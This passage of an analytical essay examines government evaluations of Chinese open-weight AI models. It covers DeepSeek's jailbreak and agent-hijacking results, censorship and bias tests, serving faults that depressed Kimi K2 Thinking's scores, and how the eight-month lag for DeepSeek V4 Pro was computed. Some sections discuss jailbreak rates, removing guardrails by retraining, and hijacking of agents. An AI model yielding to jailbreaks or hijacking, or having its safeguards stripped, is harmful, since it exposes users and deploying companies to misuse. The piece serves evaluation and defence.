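Critics can therefore say that CAISI compared a product with safeguards to a component without them. Hartford makes a version of this argument when he writes that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. He also complains that NIST did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek through its own app or API (which sends data to servers in China), through another company's hosting service, and on the user's own machines.

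His distinction is a good one because the security results apply only to people who run the weights without adding protection. Hartford attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That may explain why the weights are weak, but it doesn't make them any safer for a company to use.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that a company can deploy the bare weights outside DeepSeek's app and API. This is the main defence of CAISI's approach, because a test with DeepSeek's filters on would falsely reassure that company.

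But people also commonly use these models through hosted services. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter. Those users relied on whatever protection their host provided, so CAISI's results may overstate the risk to some of them.

Defenders can also argue that DeepSeek deserves little credit for its filters, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. This argument is strong when the concern is a malicious user with a private copy. But that user doesn't need a jailbreak, so the 94% figure also matters much less. The danger depends on what the model can do, and a DeepSeek model with a jailbreak rate of 8% would be almost as dangerous in that user's hands. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that users could also easily remove the guardrails of leading closed American models that allowed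 customers to retrain them.

The jailbreak rate matters more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because its customers can try jailbreaks but can't edit the weights. The argument about removing safeguards is even less relevant to hijacking, because the victim is the agent's owner, who has good reason to keep the defences in place.

An owner can also make a model safer. TechRepublic mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version by Huawei and Zhejiang University that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Hartford advises developers to add a separate guard model that screens both requests and answers. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI's report also urges developers to put safeguards around the models they deploy. Hartford and CAISI both accept that a model's weights need added safeguards before a company can safely offer the model to the public. CAISI's jailbreak test shows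 how much of this work DeepSeek left to the company, but not how safe the finished product would be.

Some readers extended the findings to Chinese models in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and GLM-5.2's later resistance to hijacking shows that the result generalises poorly.

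### Political narratives

CAISI's bias test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was about twice that of the American models in English and four to six times their rate in Chinese.

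TechRepublic presents these rates as shares of responses, but they may be shares of narratives. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined its score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with in an answer. On that test, which used a larger set of questions, R1-0528 scored about 26% in Chinese, and CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The 26% isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates, but it suggests that V3.1's 12% was not the worst result among DeepSeek's models.

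Hartford finds the result unsurprising because DeepSeek trained its models on Chinese data and must obey Chinese censorship law. Training data probably plays a part. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media had entered AI training data and could influence models' answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

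The original training data can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's models changed after that stage. R1 and R1-0528 were built on the same V3 base model, according to the China Media Project (2025). V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the project's sensitive questions in Chinese, but the original R1 did so for only 30%. R1-0528 then produced more answers that read like official statements. DeepSeek's later training seems to have made the models more restrictive.

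Self-hosting suits this test better than it suits the jailbreak comparison, because the aim was to find out what DeepSeek had built into its models, and a filter on DeepSeek's servers would have distorted the result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' answers about Taiwan, shows the problem. The researchers accessed Chinese models through OpenRouter, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive prompts. They concluded that a filter had blocked those prompts before they reached the model, so the errors were not evidence about its weights.

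Other researchers confirmed that the weights themselves contain censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) studied R1 on local machines and collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship. V3 answered 12.92% of the same prompts with evasive, pro-China templates and refused only 0.48% outright. A tester who counted only refusals could therefore miss most of V3's censorship, even when running the model without a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that R1's written reasoning often mentioned sensitive matters that its final answer left out, and a tester who hosts the model can see both.

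How the evaluators accessed the American models probably had little effect on the bias results. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to filter ordinary questions about Chinese history, and the American rates were low. Even if a filter removed an occasional answer, it could hardly explain the gap in Chinese between 12% for DeepSeek and 2 or 3% for the American models.

CAISI's test misses the censorship that DeepSeek adds in its app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor both questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a response. In one example that Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025, the app wrote several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then replaced them with a stock message. Fortune found censorship much less consistent in small versions of R1 that people ran on their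 own computers, but those were different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filters.

The newsletter Interconnected came closer to a direct comparison. Its writer tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on a laptop, on their developers' cloud services and on Nebius, an outside host. He asked each one about the events of 1989 and whether Xi Jinping was a good president, and found the results more nuanced than he had expected. Two questions are too few to measure a rate, but comparing a developer's service with an outside host can help separate the effects of the service's filters from those of the model's weights.

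The missing filters could make the app look less biased than the weights by CAISI's measure, even though its users would get less information. In an invented example, a model's weights repeat 12% of the party's talking points, and the app replaces a third of the answers with a message that contains none of them. If the replaced answers were typical, the score would fall to 8%.

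## Kimi K2 Thinking: whether the testers ran the model as its developer does

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. In results published on 12 December, CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

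CAISI probably ran the weights on its own servers, as it did with the Chinese models it tested in 2026. But its evaluation doesn't describe the set-up or any check that the model worked as Moonshot intended. A faulty set-up would have made K2 Thinking look weaker than it is.

The table gives K2 Thinking's scores as percentages, with the differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | Gain over V3.1 | Best closed American model's lead |
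|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | +13.8 | +16.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 0.0 | +33.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | +1.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 83.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 83.8 | +4.5 | +3.1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | +6.9 | −1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | +6.7 | +7.6 |

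K2 Thinking's scores on single questions make a serious fault in how CAISI ran the model very unlikely. It beat every other model in CAISI's table on SMT 2025, including GPT-5, and a badly loaded model would almost certainly not have done that.

The results on tasks that need tools are harder to interpret. K2 Thinking only tied with V3.1 on Cybench and gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, although Moonshot had promoted it as an agent that could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Broken tool use could produce that pattern, but it would probably have held down the CVE-Bench score too, and that score rose by 13.8 points.

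CAISI also repeated its test of political narratives. In Chinese, K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, much like R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A serving fault that garbled tool calls would be unlikely to cause such a difference between languages.

### How a self-hosted model loses points

Suppose a tester runs K2 Thinking on its own servers and asks it to fix a bug in a software project. The servers have to do several jobs that Moonshot's service does for its customers, and a mistake in any of them can lower the model's score.

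Testers first need to load the weights at the right numerical precision. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but rounds the numbers, and the small errors can build up when a model reasons at length. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the company trained large parts of the model to work with 4-bit weights and measured all its published scores that way. Testers who run the files as released therefore lose nothing to rounding compared with those scores, though they might if they compress the files further.

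The server then uses a set of rules called a chat template to turn the conversation into one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes problems with the template of an earlier Kimi model, K2-Instruct-0905, on vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a proper reply. When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a piece of code in its place.

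When the model wants to run a command, it writes a tool call in a fixed format, and the server has to recognise the call and pass it on. vLLM's parser required every call to have an identifier in Moonshot's format. If the model wrote a slightly different identifier, the parser failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's API reduces this risk by rewriting the identifiers in the conversation history before the model reads them.

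With these faults present, the model on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls in Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests, about 17% of the 1,286 produced through the company's own API. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number on vLLM rose to 1,007 according to the article's results table, or 971 according to its text.

Most of the remaining gap came from calls that failed validation. The model sometimes tried to call tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to the available tools, but vLLM had no equivalent. A self-hosting tester with the right weights and a corrected template therefore still had a less reliable agent than Moonshot's customers did.

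The tester also has to choose the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. Moonshot recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.95, which excludes the least likely words. After K2 Thinking came out, users reported strange benchmark scores, and Moonshot AI traced a significant share of them to wrong settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot's API now enforces the right values, but a self-hosted copy accepts whatever the tester enters.

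During a bug fix, the server must send the model's earlier reasoning back to it along with the results of each command. Many programs drop that reasoning because a widely used API format has no place for it, so the model's input includes what it did in the previous step but not the reasoning behind it.

Finally, the conversation can exceed the context window. Moonshot ran its tests with a window of 256,000 tokens. If a tester sets a smaller one to save memory, the model may lose the start of a long task or stop before finishing.

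### Why long tasks suffer more

Some of these faults can lower the score on any test, whether it involves science questions or software repairs. They include excessive rounding, bad sampling settings and a template that never tells the model to begin its answer. Tight output limits can also lower scores on single questions, because reasoning models write so much before they answer. Moonshot, for example, allowed K2 Thinking up to 96,000 tokens of reasoning on GPQA.

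Faulty parsing and lost reasoning mainly affect tasks with several steps. A multiple-choice question involves no tool calls and has no earlier turns from which reasoning could be lost.

A small fault is also more likely to damage performance on long tasks. Suppose, for example, that 1% of tool calls fail and that a single failure ruins the task. An agent that needs one call succeeds 99% of the time, but one that needs 50 calls succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, so the loss is usually smaller, but each retry uses some of the budget.

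MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning reduced the score from 87 to 64 on Tau², from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp (a test of web research) and from 75.7 to 67.9 on GAIA, but only from 69.4 to 67.2 on SWE-Bench Verified. MiniMax was recommending its own API in the same article, so it had some interest in reporting large losses. If K2 Thinking responds as M2 did, losing its earlier reasoning could have lowered its score on CAISI's software test by a couple of points, but not by 10 or 15.

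### Measured losses at outside hosts

Companies whose business is hosting open-weight models make these mistakes too. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports an Artificial Analysis test of the larger gpt-oss model at high reasoning effort. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, the median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at the best hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

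A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used the medium level. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the score rose to 93.3% within days. Any government office that downloaded the same old version could have made the same mistake, and nobody outside the office would have been able to point it out.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a broader test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Epoch ran several open-weight models, including K2 Thinking, and changed only the host. Every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off below the limit they had advertised. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

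Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. A careful tester would rerun it, so some of these losses wouldn't appear in a government evaluation. A more worrying finding is that hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a recent release, than with the more established Qwen3, because bugs in the serving software take time to find. The same problem could have affected CAISI's test of K2 Thinking, which took place in the month the model came out.

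Moonshot has said that differences between its API and outside hosts are widespread. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also cites Andon Labs, an independent evaluator, as confirming that Moonshot's API is much better for tool calls. Moonshot has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the API, but the vLLM results support the general point.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an API is running the advertised model. Epoch AI notes that some methods can detect compression and perhaps serving bugs, but that they require a correct local copy, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings that many hosts don't offer. Outsiders have no local copy of GPT-5 or Opus 4 to compare with the API.

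Tests can also understate a closed model's performance. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-Bench Verified when testers use its newer Responses API instead of the older chat format. CAISI's score for GPT-5 could therefore be a few points too low even without a self-hosting error.

### A test for bias on SWE-Bench Verified

If self-hosting lowered CAISI's scores, the scores should fall further below developers' own figures for self-hosted models than for closed ones. SWE-Bench Verified is a good benchmark for checking this because it requires long sequences of tool calls.

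OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5, and Moonshot reports 71.3% for K2 Thinking. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 72.5% for Opus 4.

| Model | Probable access | Developer's figure | CAISI's score | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | API | 74.9 | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| Opus 4 | API | 72.5 (via CodeSOTA) | 66.7 | 5.8 |
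| K2 Thinking | Self-hosted | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15.1 |

K2 Thinking has the largest shortfall, as a self-hosting fault would produce, but it is only 3.2 points larger than GPT-5's. The two closed models' shortfalls differ by 6.1 points, so something other than self-hosting must be able to move a shortfall by several points. Chance could also account for the 3.2-point difference. If CAISI's scores for GPT-5 and K2 Thinking came from independent samples of 489 tasks each, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.1 points.

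The table leaves out V3.1, which scored 54.8%. Lambert and Brand pointed out that this was also well below the score DeepSeek reported. V3.1's shortfall would be larger than GPT-5's only if DeepSeek's score was above 66.7%, and larger than K2 Thinking's only if DeepSeek's score was above 69.9%. Even if the shortfall was very large, adding V3.1 would bring the number of self-hosted models to only two.

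The harness is the most likely explanation for most of the shortfall. Moonshot adapted its own from a public harness called SWE-agent, rewriting the instructions and limiting how much text the tools could return. It also averaged five runs. CAISI used a general-purpose harness in its 2026 evaluations, and has itself named the harness as a likely cause of its low scores.

Epoch AI found that switching the harness could change GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% and K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. If those are percentage points, they nearly match the shortfalls of 11.9 and 15.1, and the harness could explain almost all of both shortfalls and the difference between them. The match may be partly luck, because these are the largest differences Epoch AI found, and nobody has shown that CAISI's harness was among the worst.

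The token budget may have added to the shortfall. In its 2026 evaluations, CAISI stopped each SWE-Bench task at 500,000 weighted tokens. Output counted in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the model had already read, at a further 2%. A hypothetical agent that writes 1,000 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens of results at each step, with the whole history sent back each time, would reach the limit after about 130 steps. If it wrote 5,000 tokens at each step, it would reach the limit after about 58. If CAISI used a similar limit in 2025, the limit would have penalised models that reason at length, however the testers accessed them.

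Other evaluators have also found faults in their own set-ups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after the group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

The choice of tasks matters less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* states that the company ran 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while CAISI ran 489. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 tasks OpenAI left out, the score OpenAI reported would have dropped only to about 71.5%.

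A shared harness doesn't necessarily put open-weight models at a disadvantage. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists scores for newer models that all ran on a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 96.4%, GLM 5.3 scored 95.4% and Kimi K3 scored 93.4%, against 97.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But scores this close to the maximum would hide most differences, and later models may adapt better to an unfamiliar harness than K2 Thinking did.

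The comparison puts a rough limit on the distortion from unequal access. In CAISI's results, K2 Thinking trails Opus 4 by 10.5 points and GPT-5 by 6.8. In the developers' own figures, each from the developer's preferred set-up, it trails them by 1.2 and 3.6. If access explained the whole difference, CAISI overstated Opus 4's lead by 9.3 points and GPT-5's by 3.2. The harness probably accounts for much of that, so the effect of access is likely to be smaller. K2 Thinking comes third in both sets of figures, which supports CAISI's ranking on this test, but the size of the American models' lead is much less certain.

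### How much a reproduced score proves

By 2026, CAISI was checking models it hosted itself against their developers' published results. It reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME contest. In both cases, CAISI said it did this to "rule out" errors in how it ran or configured the model.

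GPQA-Diamond is a good benchmark to check first, because developers' figures for it are reliable. Epoch AI ran eight models on it and compared its scores with the developers' published scores for seven and an outside evaluator's score for the eighth. It found no statistically significant difference for any model. A tester who gets a much lower score than the developer has therefore probably made a mistake.

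A small mistake could still go unnoticed. CAISI's scores on the test were 90.4% for V4 Pro and 91.4% for GLM-5.2, with standard errors of about 2 points, so a fault that lowered a score by 4 points could be mistaken for random variation. CAISI didn't publish how close a score had to be to count as reproduced.

The AIME check for GLM-5.2 is a useful addition because its long answers expose rounding errors and memory bugs that shorter tests miss. Moonshot uses the 2025 contest to check outside hosts for the same reason. The check would also have caught Azure's mistake with reasoning effort, which lowered the score by four problems out of 30. It can also reveal a poor prompt, such as one that omits the wording Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2.

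Neither test involves tools. A science quiz would probably have revealed the missing marker in the vLLM case, because that fault affected every kind of conversation, but it would not have revealed the stray code or the discarded tool calls. A server that dropped all earlier reasoning would also get a perfect result on the quiz, even though that fault lowered the score of MiniMax's model on Tau² by 23 points.

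Matching a developer's score on GPQA predicts little about matching its scores on long tasks, as GPT-5 shows. CAISI scored the model at 86.9% on GPQA, slightly above OpenAI's published 85.7%, but its score on SWE-Bench Verified was 11.9 points below OpenAI's. A tester who looked only at the GPQA result would have concluded that the set-up matched the developer's.

In 2026, CAISI also followed the developers' recommendations on context length, output limits, sampling, standing instructions and keeping the model's earlier reasoning. These precautions cover most of the faults described above, but CAISI doesn't mention checking the chat template or the parsing of tool calls.

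Moonshot's checks for outside hosts include a run of SWE-Bench and a tool-call test, which compares when a model calls tools and whether the calls are valid. The company completed its full set of checks in about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, and an office that already hosts these models could easily do the same. Moonshot has published the tool-call test but not the SWE-Bench check, so a government tester would have to rebuild the latter or ask Moonshot for it.

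## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how the eight-month lag was measured

On 1 May 2026, CAISI announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had previewed in April, lagged "behind the frontier by about 8 months". To get that figure, CAISI ran nine benchmarks, used a statistical model to turn the results into one ability score for each AI model, and looked for an earlier American model with a similar score. It found GPT-5, released in August 2025. If CAISI ran V4 Pro badly, the benchmark results would be wrong, and the effect on the lag in months would depend on how the later steps converted those results.

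### The nine benchmarks

SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond, OTIS-AIME and SMT were also part of the 2025 evaluations. PUMaC is a third mathematics contest, and OpenAI developed FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform built by Arizona State University. In PortBench, CAISI's private software test, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish.

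The table gives the scores as percentages, with CAISI's ability scores in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
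| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro trails Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The two are close on the other six benchmarks, and V4 Pro is ahead on four of them. The table doesn't include GPT-5, the model V4 Pro is supposed to match. CAISI placed GPT-5 on the same scale using a larger set of results, from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

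CAISI contrasted its finding with DeepSeek's own data, which it read as showing V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. DeepSeek claimed less than that. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), said that V4 Pro at maximum effort fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 on reasoning tests, which suggested a lag of about 3 to 6 months. The report rated V4 Pro slightly below the frontier closed models on public agent benchmarks, and in DeepSeek's internal tests it only approached Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of the lag therefore differ by about two to five months.

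### From scores to months

CAISI's statistical model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which students answer many questions of varying difficulty. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

**p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid of results, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ. The formula has no term for the access channel, so if a server discards a valid tool call and the task fails, the failure counts against the model's θ like any other.

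CAISI reports θ on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of success on any given task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

This is the simplest version of the theory, known as the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains that, for a given set of tasks, the total score contains all the information about ability, so it makes no difference which tasks an AI model solved. That is convenient, but a single number averages V4 Pro's abilities in mathematics, where it is close to the frontier, and hacking, where it is far behind. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an online analysis of a similar scale, tries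 using four separate abilities instead of one for this kind of reason.

CAISI's weighting of the tests therefore matters a good deal. It gives each of the five domains equal weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark in its domain, so it counts for a fifth of the total, three times as much as any one mathematics contest.

Applying those weights to the published percentages gives averages of 83.1 for GPT-5.5, 70.7 for Opus 4.6 and 63.1 for V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 20 points, of which 7.8 come from CTF-Archive-Diamond, 6.6 from ARC-AGI-2 and 3.4 from PortBench. The other six benchmarks together account for the remaining 2.2. This only approximates CAISI's calculation, which works task by task, but it supports *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), which attributed the large difference in ability scores to those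 three tests.

The last step is to calculate the lag, which is the time between American models reaching V4 Pro's level of ability and V4 Pro's release. CAISI also fitted straight trend lines to the ability of each country's leading models over time, and by that measure too the American frontier tended to be about eight months ahead.

### How far an access effect could move the lag

If V4 Pro and GPT-5 both score about 800, and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, American models gained 460 points in about eight months, or roughly 57.5 a month. If a fault in CAISI's set-up lowered V4 Pro's score by 100 points, the model would have solved half of the tasks at some level of difficulty when it should have solved 64%. Correcting the fault would shorten the lag by 100 / 57.5 ≈ 1.7 months.

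But American progress wasn't that even. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored only about 200 points more, which is 33 points a month. Since the lag depends on when American models passed V4 Pro's level, this slower rate is arguably the right one for small corrections, and a 100-point correction would then change the lag by about three months. The table shows the results at both rates, with the slower one assuming a straight line from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Another American model may have reached Opus 4.6's level earlier, which would make the true lag longer than the last column shows.

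| Points that V4 Pro lost through access | A 50% success rate should have been | Corrected lag at a constant 57.5 points a month | Corrected lag using Opus 4.6's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 7.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 100 | 64% | 6.3 months | 5 months |
| 200 | 76% | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| 460 | 93% | none | none |

These are rough calculations from rounded figures. It would take an access effect of about 460 points to erase the gap, but only 65 to 115 points to bring CAISI's result within DeepSeek's own range of 3 to 6 months. CAISI's published uncertainty for V4 Pro, ±28 points, equals less than a month either way, and it covers chance variation in the results, not mistakes in the set-up.

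In CAISI's table, each percentage point in the weighted average corresponds to roughly 23 to 26 points of ability. A fault in tool use would affect only the hacking and software tests, which make up two of the five domains. It would have to lower the average in both domains by about 10 percentage points to reduce V4 Pro's ability by 100 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 were both lower than their developers' scores, and the shortfall was 3.2 percentage points larger for Kimi K2 Thinking. A loss of 3.2 percentage points across both domains would lower V4 Pro's ability by about 30 points, which is equivalent to at most a month of lag.

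A testing fault large enough to erase the gap seems very unlikely. V4 Pro has little left to gain in mathematics, so most of the missing points would have to come from three other tests. Its score would have to rise from 32% to 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 44% to 78% on PortBench and from 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI doesn't list ARC-AGI-2 among the tests it ran with an agent, so broken tool calls can't explain V4 Pro's result there. Wrong sampling settings or a bad conversation template could explain it, but they would probably also have lowered V4 Pro's score on GPQA, where CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result.

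The way CAISI accessed the American models could also have made the lag look too short. If filters blocked some of GPT-5's hacking attempts during testing, GPT-5 belongs higher on the scale, and American models reached V4 Pro's level before August 2025. CAISI didn't state in May how it accessed the American models or whether their filters were on. Filters don't appear to have affected GPT-5.5's scores, which match, after rounding, those CAISI reported in July 2026 for a version with its filters off, but there is no similar check for GPT-5.

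### Held-out tests and who sees the questions

A published test can end up in developers' training data, sometimes with its answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, said this is why governments need their own tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He said models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so they have to be tested on questions they have never seen. CAISI counted PortBench and its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as held-out and uncontaminated.

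V4 Pro did much worse against Opus 4.6 on those two tests than on most of the public ones. This is some evidence that DeepSeek trained on public questions, but two other results weaken it. V4 Pro also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. And GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has nearly the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro, trailing Opus 4.6 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. Weaker models may simply keep up on tests that most models now do well on and fall behind on harder ones.

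Because CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself, DeepSeek never received a PortBench task, but the American developers may have. If CAISI used cloud APIs to access their models in May, as it did in July, each task and the model's attempt at it passed through machines run by the developer or its cloud partner. CAISI could keep the hidden tests that grade the attempts on its own machines. A developer that wanted to train on PortBench would then have the tasks but would have to work out good solutions, which a team of engineers could do.

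Being tested doesn't change a model's weights, so a question exposed in testing can only help a model trained later. GPT-5.5 could have benefited if CAISI had already sent PortBench tasks to an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't have, because it was already on sale when CAISI introduced PortBench, after its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. A leak would therefore exaggerate the 460-point gap but barely affect the match between V4 Pro and GPT-5, which is the basis for the eight-month lag. Even the effect on the gap would be modest. If a leak had raised GPT-5.5's PortBench score from 60%, Opus 4.6's level, to 78%, it would account for about 40 of the 460 points.

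The protection against this is contractual. Companies that sell API access commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, and some offer not to store it. CAISI also has testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither of its 2026 reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai describes the terms that covered its questions. No leak of either test is publicly known. Calling ARC-AGI-2 "uncontaminated" is a little strong, though, since CAISI explains that "semi-private" means a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

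### The criticisms and CAISI's answers

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of it and a fuller account of the statistical method. The July report describes PortBench in a short paragraph, and by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. In separate guidance for evaluators, CAISI suggests a reasonable compromise of publishing a representative sample of tasks and holding out the rest. When evaluators can't share transcripts of a private test, CAISI recommends that they disclose the configurations and how staff checked the transcripts for cheating. Publishing twenty PortBench tasks would let DeepSeek's users find out whether V4 Pro fails because it can't do the work or because of how CAISI set the tasks.

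V4 Pro's hacking score is open to a different complaint, because CAISI gave it only a subset of the 285 puzzles and used the statistical model to estimate how it would have done on all of them. In principle, this method adjusts for the difficulty of the subset. If V4 Pro solved half of an unusually easy subset, the estimate for the full set would be below half. But as the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook explains, the reason for the missing results matters. The estimate is fair if CAISI lost runs at random, but too low if the longest runs crashed because of a server fault and V4 Pro would have solved many of those puzzles.

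CAISI marked the score as an estimate but did not say how large the subset was or why it used one. The July report repeats the 32% without an error margin, although V4 Pro's other scores have one. Later that month, in a joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did explain that their estimate of the model's hacking ability had a wider error margin because they had based it on a single benchmark.

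An error in the hacking score would have a limited effect on the lag, because hacking counts for a fifth of the total. If V4 Pro's true hacking score were 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's, its ability score would rise by about 70 points and the lag would shrink by one to two months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that V4 Pro placed between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's own hacking tasks, which gives CAISI's placing some outside support.

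Brand and Lambert object more broadly to how CAISI elicited the models' abilities. CAISI ran its agents in a simple loop with basic tools and a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They write that benchmarks run this way suggest models can't yet port applications to another programming language, even though the software project Bun had been ported with a million changed lines. They want each model tested in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for it.

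CAISI kept the harness and token budgets the same for every model so that the results would be comparable. Letting each developer choose them would make the results depend partly on harness quality, and it would help Anthropic's models as well as V4 Pro. Even Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap, with Brand placing the best open models closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

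They also point out that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards, which CAISI disclosed. Its scores therefore can't be compared with outside results, but the difference probably has little effect on the gap between the models because CAISI scored them all the same way.

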